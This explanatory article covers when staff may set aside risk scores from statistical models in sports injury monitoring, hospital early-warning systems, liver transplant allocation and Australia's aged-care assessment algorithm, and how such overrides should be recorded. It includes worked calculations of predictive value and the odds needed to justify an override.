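# Overriding risk scores in sports medicine and clinical dashboards: when to set a model's score aside, and how to record it

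## Risk scores and dashboards in sport and hospitals

Sports clubs and hospitals increasingly monitor athletes and patients on dashboards, which are screens that turn data about each person into a risk score and show it as a colour. A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely an event is within a stated period. The event might be a muscle injury in the next seven days, or the onset of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, in the next few hours. Staff use the score to help decide whether to train, rest, examine or treat the person.

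Staff sometimes have good reason not to follow a risk score. A team doctor may know that a player rated green, or low risk, spent the night vomiting. An override is a recorded decision by an authorised person that a score will not govern a case. Clubs and hospitals have to decide when an override is justified, who may make one and what to record. To do this, they need some idea of where the score comes from and how often it is wrong.

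### From training data to a coloured flag

On a Tuesday morning, a professional football club might have five kinds of data about one of its midfielders. A GPS unit in her vest has recorded how far and how fast she ran in every session of the past month. After each session she rated how hard it felt on a ten-point scale, and software multiplied her rating by the minutes played to calculate her training load. At breakfast she answered questions on her phone about sleep, soreness and mood. A wearable sensor measured her heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats, which sports scientists treat as a rough sign of recovery. Her medical record lists a hamstring strain from last season.

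These inputs are common. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Construction and application of a model for predicting athletes’ injury risk*, collected much the same set daily from 300 male professional footballers over two seasons. The review *Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Sport Performance and Health Monitoring* sorts the usual inputs into external load (distance, sprints, accelerations), internal load (heart rate, perceived exertion, sleep, fatigue) and functional tests such as jump height or a difference in strength between the legs. Wu, Brooke-Wavell and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary prediction of running-related injuries using machine learning*, added genetic variants, nutrition and body composition for 142 competitive runners, whom they followed weekly for a year.

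A model fitted to earlier seasons, where the injuries are known, takes the midfielder's inputs and gives a probability of, say, 12% that she will be injured in the coming week. The club has set a threshold of 8%, the score at which the dashboard raises a flag (a visible warning) or recommends an action. Her tile turns amber, and a line beside it recommends less sprinting. The sports scientist usually looks first, partly to check the data, since a GPS unit left running on the team bus can record the bus's movement as sprints. The physiotherapist asks about her hamstring and tests it, and the doctor considers anything medical. The coach, who may see only the colour, has to decide before training what the midfielder will do.

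The colours have no agreed meaning. *Red, amber, or green?*, a paper on athlete monitoring in team sport, describes traffic-light systems as widely used but with no standard for how clubs implement them. Amber may mean at one club that a model's probability has passed a threshold, and at another that the player slept badly.

Kitman Labs, which sells software for managing athletes, offers a commercial version of this chain. The company says its Risk Advisor tool applies machine learning to injury history and exposure data, including minutes played and perceived exertion, to identify players at higher risk. It also says that players report wellness, pain and soreness through an app or kiosk so that staff can review the answers before activity begins, that a daily display shows each athlete's readiness, and that coaches receive status and alerts on a separate app. There is little published evidence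 on how often warnings from injury models in general precede injuries.

The nearest hospital counterpart in Britain is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians designed to identify patients whose condition is getting worse. A nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement is given zero to three points according to how far it is from normal, and a patient on supplementary oxygen gets two more. Patients need an urgent clinical review if their total reaches five, and an emergency assessment if it reaches seven. The score is a sum of points, not a probability, but it serves the same purpose of ranking people by risk and prompting someone to act. Newer models for sepsis and deterioration run inside the electronic patient record and recalculate a score as new results arrive.

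Risk scores in hospitals and sport share a design, but they differ in ways that matter when evidence from one setting is applied to the other. The hospital early warning score has published thresholds and a set response, and it concerns a danger that is hours away. Clubs often set their own threshold for an injury score and leave staff to negotiate the response each morning, and the injury will probably not happen that week whatever the score is.

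### What a flag is worth

For example, a squad of 25 players over 40 weeks gives 1,000 player-weeks. If 40 of those end in an injury, the base rate (how often the event happens in the whole group, before anyone knows a score) is 4%. In *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload*, Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020) found a similar rate at a club in Serie A, Italy's top football division, with 70 non-contact injuries in 1,919 player-weeks over three seasons, or 3.6%.

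Now give the squad a fairly good model. Its sensitivity, the share of injury weeks that it flags, is 70%. Its specificity, the share of injury-free weeks that it leaves unflagged, is 80%. Over the season the dashboard produces this:

| | Injury follows | No injury follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 28 | 192 | 220 |
| No flag | 12 | 768 | 780 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flags, 28 precede an injury. That share, 12.7%, is the positive predictive value: the proportion of flagged people to whom the event then happens. In general,

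positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

which here is 0.028 ÷ (0.028 + 0.192). Roughly seven flags in eight come to nothing, and the cause is the base rate more than any great defect in the model. There are 24 injury-free weeks for every injury week, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them swamps the true ones. If the base rate were 20%, the same model would have a positive predictive value of about 47%. To reach 50% at the squad's actual base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 97%.

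The flags are still informative. A flagged player is about three times as likely to get hurt as the average player, and an unflagged one has a risk of 1.5%. But a coach who eased training at every flag would do so five or six times a week, and in 192 of the 220 cases the player would not have been injured anyway. The dashboard would also give no warning of 12 injuries. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the flags are, because the model classifies 79.6% of the weeks correctly, while a dashboard that never raised a flag would be right 96% of the time.

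Lowering the threshold catches more injuries but raises more false flags, and raising it does the opposite. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers report discrimination, which is how well the scores separate those who go on to have the event from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen injury week has a higher score than a randomly chosen injury-free week. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example would have an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the shape of the rest of its curve.

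Discrimination concerns only the ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequency, so in a well-calibrated model about 10% of the player-weeks scored at 10% end in injury. A model can rank well and be badly calibrated. Doubling every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the players, and so the AUC, unchanged, but a true risk of 6% would appear as 12% and set off the midfielder's amber flag. The same thing can happen less obviously when a club buys a model developed in a setting with twice as many injuries. Calibration is arguably the more important property for anyone deciding whether to override a particular score, because they must weigh the stated 12% against something else they know.

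### The workload ratio and its critics

Many dashboards display a simpler number, the acute:chronic workload ratio (or workload ratio), either on its own or among a model's inputs. It is the latest week's training load divided by the average weekly load over the last four weeks, including the latest. If the midfielder's load was 2,100 units this week after three weeks at 1,300, her four-week average is 1,500 and her ratio is 1.4. The recent load is meant to represent fatigue and the longer average fitness, so a high ratio is meant to identify a player who is doing more than her body is ready for.

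The review *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete* describes the first study of the acute:chronic workload ratio, in elite cricket fast bowlers. Bowlers with a ratio of 0.99 or below had a 4% likelihood of injury in the next seven days, and at 1.5 or above the risk was two to four times as high. A later paper proposed a range of 0.8 to 1.3, which Sports Injury Bulletin's *The acute:chronic workload ratio* describes as a "sweet spot". The midfielder's ratio is above that range. The ratio spread quickly into consensus statements and commercial software.

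Impellizzeri and colleagues made the most damaging criticism. They took the Serie A data, in which an earlier analysis had linked the ratio to injuries, and replaced the four-week average in the denominator with invented values. With the real averages, a one-unit rise in the ratio was associated with 2.45 times the odds of injury. When they divided every player's weekly load by the same constant, 1,510, the odds ratio was 1.95. When they divided by random numbers with a similar spread, it averaged 1.53. Changing the constant from 500 to 2,500 raised the odds ratio from 1.25 to 3.02, although dividing every load by the same number cannot change which player-weeks rank highest. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from rescaling the latest week's load, and the four-week average, which is supposed to measure fitness, adds little.

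The difference between 2.45 and 1.95 is weak evidence for the ratio, because the uncertainty around both figures is wide and the data come from one club. The ratio's poor predictive performance is a bigger problem. Its AUC in these data was 0.574, compared with 0.544 for the latest week's load alone and 0.5 for chance. Impellizzeri and colleagues concluded that sports medicine should drop the ratio.

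Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, are milder. They pooled 16 studies with 797 athletes and found that higher ratios were associated with more injuries, by about 0.35 of a standard deviation. If the ratios of injured and uninjured players follow bell curves of equal width, that gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, so the two papers disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. The studies varied enormously. For injuries that cost playing time, which clubs most want to foresee, the pooled association was practically zero (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.37). The association was as strong for contact injuries as for non-contact ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes injuries to unprepared tissue.

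Ding and colleagues also raise the possibility of reverse causation. A player whose tendon has begun to ache may train less before anyone diagnoses an injury, and the ratio then reflects the injury already under way. *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* criticises the ratio's construction, citing the arbitrary time windows, the number of subjective choices open to the analyst and the ratio's failure when a load is zero. A player who has done nothing for four weeks, for example, has no ratio. Ding and colleagues would keep the ratio as one contextual indicator among several. On either view, staff lose little information when they set aside a flag based on the workload ratio alone.

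### How mature the injury models are

Machine-learning models that combine many inputs do better than this, at least in published studies. Palermi, Pucciatti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Medicine*, reviewed literature up to the end of 2024 and give typical AUCs for injury prediction of about 0.70 to 0.85. The model in the worked example falls in that range, so its 192 false flags fairly illustrate what can happen when a club uses a model with a respectable published AUC. Palermi and colleagues note that, because injuries are rare, a model can have high accuracy and still raise too many false alarms for clinical use. They add that much of the evidence is retrospective and that models from a single team often perform poorly elsewhere. Some data sets may also suffer from label leakage, where the inputs include information that exists only because of the injury,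 which makes the model look better than it is.

The fullest survey of the field is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine* by Lindskog, Heder Ternell and colleagues (2026). They searched three databases in February 2026 and included 97 studies, of which 34 used models to forecast injury risk; others dealt with scans, concussion or recovery. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.985. The highest was for a model of 64 elite runners, but the same model's AUC on test data was 0.891.

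Most of these figures come from internal cross-validation, in which researchers split one data set, fit the model on part of it and test it on the rest. Of the 97 studies, 68 relied on this method. The players in both parts are typically measured with the same devices, and the same medical staff record their injuries in the same way. Another 15 studies had no validation at all. Only four used outside data, including one of a model of non-contact leg injuries in 312 professional footballers, which had an AUC of 0.759. About as few studies reported calibration. For most published models, it is therefore unknown whether a score of 12% corresponds to a 12% chance of injury outside the original setting. Lindskog and colleagues did not grade the studies for risk of bias, so they leave open which of the high figures are trustworthy, but they conclude that these tools are exploratory aids and not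 ready for routine use.

They also looked for studies that had used predictions in practice. Two had built AI into rehabilitation programmes, one of them a randomised trial after knee ligament surgery. They found only one on prevention, *Association between the use of daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)* by Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2025), which comes closest to testing whether showing people an injury score helps.

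The study followed track-and-field athletes in France for 38 weeks from October 2022. Athletes filled in two questionnaires a day about their sleep, fatigue, pain, mood, training and injuries. The researchers used the first four weeks of data to fit a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, and refitted it every week after that. From the fifth week, any athlete who completed both questionnaires could see an estimated risk of injury for the next day, from 0% to 100%, along with the model's AUC and how much each answer contributed to the estimate. Every evening, athletes rated from 0 to 100 how far they had used the estimate to adapt their training. The main outcome was injury burden, the number of days with injury per 1,000 hours of athletics.

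The analysis included 112 of the 897 eligible athletes. During the months with feedback, these athletes answered both questionnaires on only 31% of days, looked at an average of 57% of the estimates available to them, and rated their use of the estimates at 36 out of 100. The model's mean AUC was 0.63. In the squad of the worked example, a model with that AUC and the same 192 false flags would catch only about 14 of the 40 injuries, again assuming bell-shaped scores. Its positive predictive value would be about 7%.

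The main analysis found no association between using the estimates and injury burden. For each extra point of reported use, burden changed by a factor of 0.992 (95% confidence interval 0.977 to 1.007). Among the 76 athletes who had answered on at least 9% of days, more use was associated with less injury, and Dandrieux and colleagues put the reduction at 19% for every ten points. This second result is weak evidence because the researchers ran the analysis at every possible minimum response rate, and 9% is one cut-off among many. Assumptions about the missing days could also reverse the direction of the association. Use of the estimates was associated with a lower burden if athletes were assumed to be healthy on all of those days, and with a higher burden if they were assumed to be injured. The researchers also did not assign athletes to use or ignore the feedback, so those who used it may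 simply have been more careful.

The study is also limited as a guide for clubs because its athletes, whose average age was 34, read their scores alone on a website. No physiotherapist examined them before they acted on the scores, and no coach changed their sessions. The study therefore gives little reason to think that simply showing athletes an injury score prevents injuries, and it did not test whether the same score would help if it were used by staff who could question it. *Effect of an unsupervised multidomain intervention integrating education, exercises, psychological techniques* (Iatropoulos, Dandrieux and Blanco, 2025), from an overlapping team, sets out the plan for a randomised trial that combines machine-learning feedback with education, exercises and psychological techniques. Even a clear benefit in that trial would not by itself show how much of the improvement came from the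 score.

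## What counts as an override

An override is a recorded decision by an authorised person to set aside a risk score, or only the action it recommends, in a single case. The model goes on scoring everyone else as before. A flag that nobody reads has not been overridden, because nobody decided anything. A physiotherapist who has no authority over an injury flag but tells the midfielder to sprint anyway is breaking the club's rule rather than overriding the score, even if she is right about the hamstring. An unrecorded decision does not count either, because it leaves nothing to review.

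### Five acts behind one button

A dashboard with a single "override" button can record five different acts as if they were the same. Any of the five could apply to the midfielder from the earlier example, who has a score of 12% when the club threshold is 8%.

| Act | Example | Who is affected | What should stay visible | What is lost if the original is overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong input | Removing a bus journey from her GPS data | The player, in every later score that uses the same data | Old and new input, old and new score | Evidence of how often the data are wrong |
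| Marking the score as not valid for now | Suspending the score while she is ill | The player, until a stated end date | The score, marked as suspended, and the end date | Any later check on how the model performs in such cases |
| Replacing the score or category | Changing amber to green | The player, and anyone competing with her for the same resource | Both ratings and who made the second | The comparison between the model and the doctor |
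| Departing from the recommended action | Leaving the 12% in place but letting her sprint | The player | The score, the recommendation and what she did instead | The fact that somebody knowingly accepted the risk |
| Changing the threshold or model for everyone | Raising the threshold from 8% to 15% | The whole squad | Both versions and the date of the change | Any fair comparison of flags before and after |

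Suspending a score, replacing it or departing from its recommendation is an override, because someone decides not to use the score or follow its advice. Correcting an input is not an override, because the software recalculates the score and staff use the new one as usual. Changing a threshold is a policy change rather than an override, and it also affects players nobody had in mind. A coach who raised the threshold to get rid of one player's amber tile would also remove the warning for a teammate scored at 10%.

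A doctor who knows that a score is meaningless this week can suspend it instead of entering her own estimate. If she enters 40% for a player with a fever, her guess will look like a calculation, and a later analyst may treat it as one. Suspending the score is more honest, provided that its tile turns grey rather than disappearing, since staff could easily mistake a missing warning for a good sign. The suspension also needs an end date, or the player may still have no score weeks after recovering.

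Replacing a score is easy to confuse with going against the recommendation based on it, because the midfielder is allowed to sprint in both cases. A doctor replaces the score when they think 12% is too high. If they accept the 12% but let her play in a cup final, they disagree only about whether the risk is worth taking. If the software records that second decision as a change from amber to green, anyone reviewing the season will count it as a case in which the doctor thought the model was wrong.

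Overwriting the model's rating removes information the club needs to evaluate both the model and the doctor. In the squad described earlier, the model raised 220 flags in a season, and 28 of them preceded an injury. Suppose the doctor changed 40 of those flags to green, and two of the 40 were followed by an injury. If the club keeps both ratings, it can see that the injury rate was 5% for the flags she cancelled and 14.4% (26 of 180) for those she left alone. Her choices were apparently informative, although a proper review would have to ask whether her decisions also changed who got hurt. If her green replaces the original amber, the file shows only 180 flags, 26 of which preceded an injury. The model's positive predictive value then appears to be 14.4% instead of 12.7%, and the club can't tell whether the doctor's changes added anything.

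### Ignored flags, unread flags and standing exceptions

Ignoring a flag or dismissing it unread has the same result as overriding it, but is not an override. If a coach never opens the dashboard, the midfielder sprints just as she would have if a doctor had considered the 12% and accepted it. A physiotherapist who clears twenty alerts in ten seconds to reach the next screen has dismissed them unread. This second case is more troublesome for a reviewer because the file records a click that can be mistaken for a judgement. A club that counts every cleared flag as an override will overestimate how often its staff disagree with the model, and may blame the model for a problem caused by too many alerts.

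A standing exception is a rule, written in advance, that exempts a defined group of cases from the score. For example, a club might decide before the season that the workload ratio will not count for a player returning from a long absence until she has completed four weeks of training. Whoever later applies the rule only checks that she fits the description. Staff made the judgement when the club adopted the rule, so they could debate it calmly, without a particular player or match in mind. Standing exceptions also treat like cases alike. However, they cover only what somebody foresaw, and they can remain in force after the reasons for them have gone if nobody has the job of reviewing them.

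Liver transplantation in the United States uses both standing exceptions and individual overrides. The transplant network ranks adult patients by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which runs from 6 to 40 and estimates, mainly from blood tests, how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. A patient with a small liver cancer may have fairly good blood tests and so a low score, even though the tumour could soon grow too large for a transplant to be an option. The network's rules therefore give patients whose tumours meet published criteria a higher score (known as exception points) after a waiting period.

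If no published rule covers a patient's rarer complication, the hospital can request a particular score and explain why. A panel from a national board of transplant professionals then votes on the request. This vote is a peer-reviewed override because it replaces one patient's score, whereas the cancer rule is a standing exception. Hospitals have to renew exceptions periodically, and the score calculated from the blood tests stays on record beside the exception score.

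The procedure is elaborate because each liver is offered to a single list of people, so a patient who moves up pushes others down. The cancer rule was also explicit, which let the network correct it. The points first awarded in 2002 were too generous, since cancer patients were getting livers faster than other patients with similar need, and the network soon reduced them.

A football club has no waiting list of this kind and cannot hold a vote before Tuesday training. It could still copy the written criteria, the renewal date and the practice of keeping the original score. It could also ask an outside doctor to review a sample of overrides after the season.

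### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia has tried the opposite approach in aged care, where a national scheme bars staff from replacing most of an algorithm's results. Older people who want government-funded help at home through the Support at Home programme answer questions from an assessor, who enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, issues the formal decision. The eight ongoing funding levels range from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year. An error of one level can mean a difference of 5,300 to 20,000 dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

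These levels are categories of need with no probabilities attached, so calibration in the earlier sense does not apply to them. They raise the same question as risk scores about who can set a result aside, and the Australian dispute has produced an unusually full public record on that question.

Assessors could override the tool during its early trials, a departmental official told a Senate inquiry, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that early departmental guidance also promised them an override. Officials told the inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove it. The ban on overrides took effect on 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act and Support at Home began.

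The software still had a working override function, however. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes how the function prompted the assessor for a reason. An updated assessment manual, published the day before the scheme started, limited its use to short-term services, such as end-of-life and restorative care, and to residential care. Assessors recommending ongoing home support had to accept the level that the algorithm produced. The department planned to monitor use of the function and to contact organisations whose staff went beyond the guidance. These assessors lacked the authority that the definition of an override requires, so using the function to raise someone from level 3 to level 4 would have broken the rules.

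The legal source of the ban was disputed. The department relied on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which prescribes the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, delivered in March 2026, Scarr (2026) objected that this rule makes no reference to overriding and that the prohibition appeared in a user guide. He sat on the Senate committee that had scrutinised the rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that such guidance would follow. However, a rule that fixes the result for each set of answers leaves no room for another result, whether or not it mentions overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later also concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions. Rewriting the guide would therefore not have been enough to allow overrides.

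At the inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checked that assessors had filled in the tool as their training required. By that account, the delegate could question the inputs but could not reject the output. The hearing also established that the algorithm does not use assessors' free-text notes. Assessors use those notes to write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding. A fact with no field of its own therefore cannot change a person's level, however important it is.

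Pocock later told the Senate about a woman in her seventies, whom he called Donna, who was in hospital in Canberra with confusion and an infected wound. She had been getting lost in her own neighbourhood and was not eating. The algorithm put her at level 1, which pays for less than two hours of care a week, and she stayed in hospital because the staff could not safely send her home. Pocock is a critic of the scheme, and his account of this one case does not show whether the assessor's answers were complete. If they were, correcting them would not have helped her.

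### Why editing an answer is a different power

Until mid-2026, assessors could not edit an assessment after finalising it. Delegates could request a correction within 42 days of a decision if they found an error. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes training materials for a new function, due from 29 June. It lets a delegate send an assessment back before the final decision so that the assessor can reopen and amend it. The delegate then sees both the original and revised results.

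This is a sensible way to correct an input, and it keeps the original visible. Kathy Eagar, a professor and a prominent critic of the tool, called it "a potential workaround", because it leaves the ban in place. Editing changes the assessor's answers, and the algorithm calculates a new level from them. An override leaves the answers alone and assigns a different level. If the answers contain a mistake, editing is the right remedy. If the answers are accurate and the level is still wrong for this person, editing can change the level only if someone enters different answers, at least one of which will usually be false. The independent MP Monique Ryan made the same point in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, when she said that the assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong".

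An assessor who believes that Donna needs much more than two hours a week therefore has a motive to record that she cannot climb stairs when she can. This is a prediction from how the scheme works, not a finding about what assessors have done. The motive is strong because the false answer may help someone the assessor has just met, while the harm falls on people who use the record later. A care worker may plan around a disability that does not exist. The department, which says it will keep refining the algorithm, would be using false data to do so. The file would also show the assessor agreeing with the algorithm when the assessor thought it was wrong.

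Pocock told the Senate that officials had declined to explain how the algorithm works, partly because people could then "game the system". Secrecy is a weak defence if an assessor can change an answer, rerun the algorithm and see how the level changes. A legitimate way to disagree with the result would be a better defence, because it would remove much of the reason to cheat.

The same temptation can arise in a club. If the dashboard lets a physiotherapist change a soreness rating but not question the flag, she may change a three to an eight to get a player a day's rest. The player's history then includes a soreness rating he never gave.

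### The bill and the escalation route

In June 2026 the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors depart from the algorithm's result when, in their professional judgement, it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement had each contributed. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a fresh assessment if they believed the algorithm had classified them wrongly.

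The government preferred narrower changes. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* describes how the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. Standing exceptions like this one give a whole group priority without requiring each person to argue for it, but they do nothing for someone with a less familiar disease that progresses just as fast. The government had also ordered a three-month review of the tool, but Egan's *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026) reported that human oversight was outside the review's scope.

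The Senate passed Ruston's bill by 32 votes to 20 on 2 July, according to the official record in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). During the debate, Senator Nita Green, speaking for the government, promised a different remedy. In "extenuating circumstances", where the tool had not captured a person's complex needs, staff could escalate the case to the System Governor (the department head's role under the Act), who could adjust the outcome. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the same day that he expected this to apply to very few assessments, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026).

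Escalation of this kind would count as an override, because an official could replace the level without anyone changing the answers. Unlike the bill, it would require the assessor who met the person to persuade someone who had not. Transplant hospitals accept a similar arrangement, but their requests go to practising specialists from outside the hospital, whereas the Australian requests would go to the department that runs the algorithm. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman doubted escalation would be sufficient.

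### Testing the government's reasons

The government's main reason for the ban was consistency. Green told the Senate that under the earlier programme, assessors approved 20% to 25% of packages nationally at level 4, then the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People with similar needs got different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. By the time the new Act began, $4 billion of unspent care money had built up in people's accounts, and the government took this as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed.

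The large regional gap is the best evidence the government offered, but it is not conclusive. Senator Penny Allman-Payne replied that people in one place might have more complex needs than people in another, and a comparison of approval rates cannot rule that out unless it adjusts for need. Unspent money is even more ambiguous, since a person may leave funds unused because no local provider has staff. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Rae himself attributed a later underspend in the sector to providers' limited capacity.

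An algorithm guarantees that identical answers lead to identical levels, but two assessors may answer differently about the same person. About 24% of assessments took place by telephone, where an assessor cannot watch somebody try to stand up. Two people can also have matching answers but different needs that the questions miss, in which case giving them the same level is wrong for at least one of them.

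Green's objection had most force against the wording of the bill, under which neither the tool nor the rules could limit an assessor's discretion. Discretion that broad might well bring back the old regional differences. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. But these are arguments against an unlimited override. When assessors used the override for short-term services, the department already required a reason and planned regular monitoring. It could have applied the same controls to ongoing support, limited the permitted grounds and sent the largest changes to a second reviewer, but neither the ban nor the bill took this approach.

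The government's other reasons were cost and delay. Green cited departmental advice that the bill would add an estimated five months to waiting times and have "significant" costs, but gave no figure for the costs. When funding is limited, more care for one person can mean a longer wait for another, as with livers. But costs would be large only if assessors raised many people's levels. That would mean either that the assessors were too generous or that the algorithm gives too little, and the estimate doesn't show which. The department could find out at little cost by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, with no effect on funding, and then following a sample of the people for whom that level differed from the algorithm's.

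The department defended the algorithm's accuracy by pointing to the more than 22,000 assessments used to build it. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data from the 2023 trial, mainly considered whether the assessments were suitable for a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It said that whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It also advised that a classification system intended for funding should run for a period without affecting anyone's money. That advice is hard to reconcile with the launch, in which the algorithm's level was binding from the first day.

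In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) of 4 June, Rae also noted that only about half of one per cent of assessments go to review. The low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because many older people will not know how to challenge a level or will not have the energy to do it. By Liao's figures, the department received 989 requests between the launch and early June, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the two combined. Most of the other closed requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so 59% cannot be the error rate for all assessments, but it is high enough that the low number of requests offers little reassurance.

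### The position in December 2026

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings of the report the Ombudsman published on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation route.

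In November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reported. A law worded that way might not give the same power to non-clinical staff, who carry out some of the home support assessments, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026).

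Ruston's bill has passed the Senate but has not become law. The government expects the escalation route to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. Until then, neither the assessor nor the delegate can replace a level of ongoing home support. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong can correct the answers that produced it, and the older person has 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department to reconsider.

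## Which facts justify setting a score aside

Ruston's bill would not help Australian assessors decide what counts as a good reason to think the algorithm is wrong. The ground of an override is the fact or reason a person gives to justify it, and some grounds are much better than others. The best-known account of a good ground comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of statistical formulas.

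### Meehl's broken-leg argument

Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. The formula gives one professor an 84% probability of going this Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

A sociologist might use a formula that predicts well, on average, whether a professor will go out on Friday. If the sociologist learns that one professor has a broken leg, a fact that the formula leaves out and that all but settles the question, the sociologist should drop the prediction for that professor and keep using the formula for everyone else. A broken-leg case is one in which a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model leaves out.

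Developers have a sensible reason to leave rare facts such as a hip cast out of a model, since too few people in the data have one to estimate its effect. But there are many such facts, and together they affect a sizeable group of people, so the rarity of each one is no argument against allowing overrides.

Meehl stressed that anyone can confirm the cast by looking at it, and that everyone agrees about what it does to a person's mobility. He thought the usual reasons for going against a formula had neither feature. A parole board may believe, for instance, that a prisoner's new relationship will keep him out of trouble, but it can't be sure how solid the relationship is, or that a solid one would have that effect.

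Meehl also warned that people see broken-leg exceptions far too often. Writing later with a colleague, he reviewed decades of studies that had compared human predictions with formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Suppose a doctor and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 100. They are right or wrong together on the other 900, and exactly one of them is right on each of the 100. A doctor who was right on 60 of those would finish with 20 more correct predictions than the formula. Since people generally finished level or behind in the studies, they must have been wrong, on average, at least half the time when they went against the formula. Meehl's explanation was that people remember the formula's mistakes they could have prevented and forget the new ones they would have added.

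Meehl recognised that a doctor can disagree with a formula without knowing anything extra. She may give poor sleep more weight than the formula does, or weigh it differently from day to day. Suppose she disagrees with the formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them she knows of a "broken leg", an important fact that the formula leaves out, and she is right in 16. She is right in only 30 of the other 80, so her total is 46, against 54 for the formula. If she overrode the formula only in the 20 broken-leg cases, the total would be 66. This is why Meehl suggested that clinicians might do best to depart from a formula only on a clear-cut fact. He knew of no study that had tested whether people can do this.

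The first premise is weaker for sports injuries than for the formulas Meehl had in mind, because so few injury models have been tested on outside data. A team doctor should therefore defer less to an injury score than Meehl thought clinicians should defer to a well-tested formula. His point about memory still applies, because a weak model doesn't make the doctor's own hunches more accurate.

### How strong a new fact has to be

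A broken thigh bone is enough by itself to justify setting a score aside. Most of what a physiotherapist learns before training only changes the probability of injury, and she has to judge whether the change is large enough. An override is justified when the score and the new fact together put that probability on the other side of the threshold from the score alone.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. A new fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is among players who go on to be injured divided by how common it is among those who do not. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

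Suppose a winger has a score of 5% and his club's threshold is 10%. A fact that multiplies his odds by 4 raises them to about 0.21, a probability of about 17%, which is above the threshold and justifies an override. A fact that multiplies his odds by 1.5 raises the probability to only about 7% and does not justify one, even though the physiotherapist who noticed it is right that his risk has gone up.

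The break-even multiplier is the odds at the threshold divided by the odds at the score:

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.1.

It depends heavily on how far the score is from the threshold:

| Score | Multiplier needed to cross a 10% threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | above 11 |
| 5% | above 2.1 |
| 8% | above 1.3 |
| 15% | below 0.63 |
| 30% | below 0.26 |

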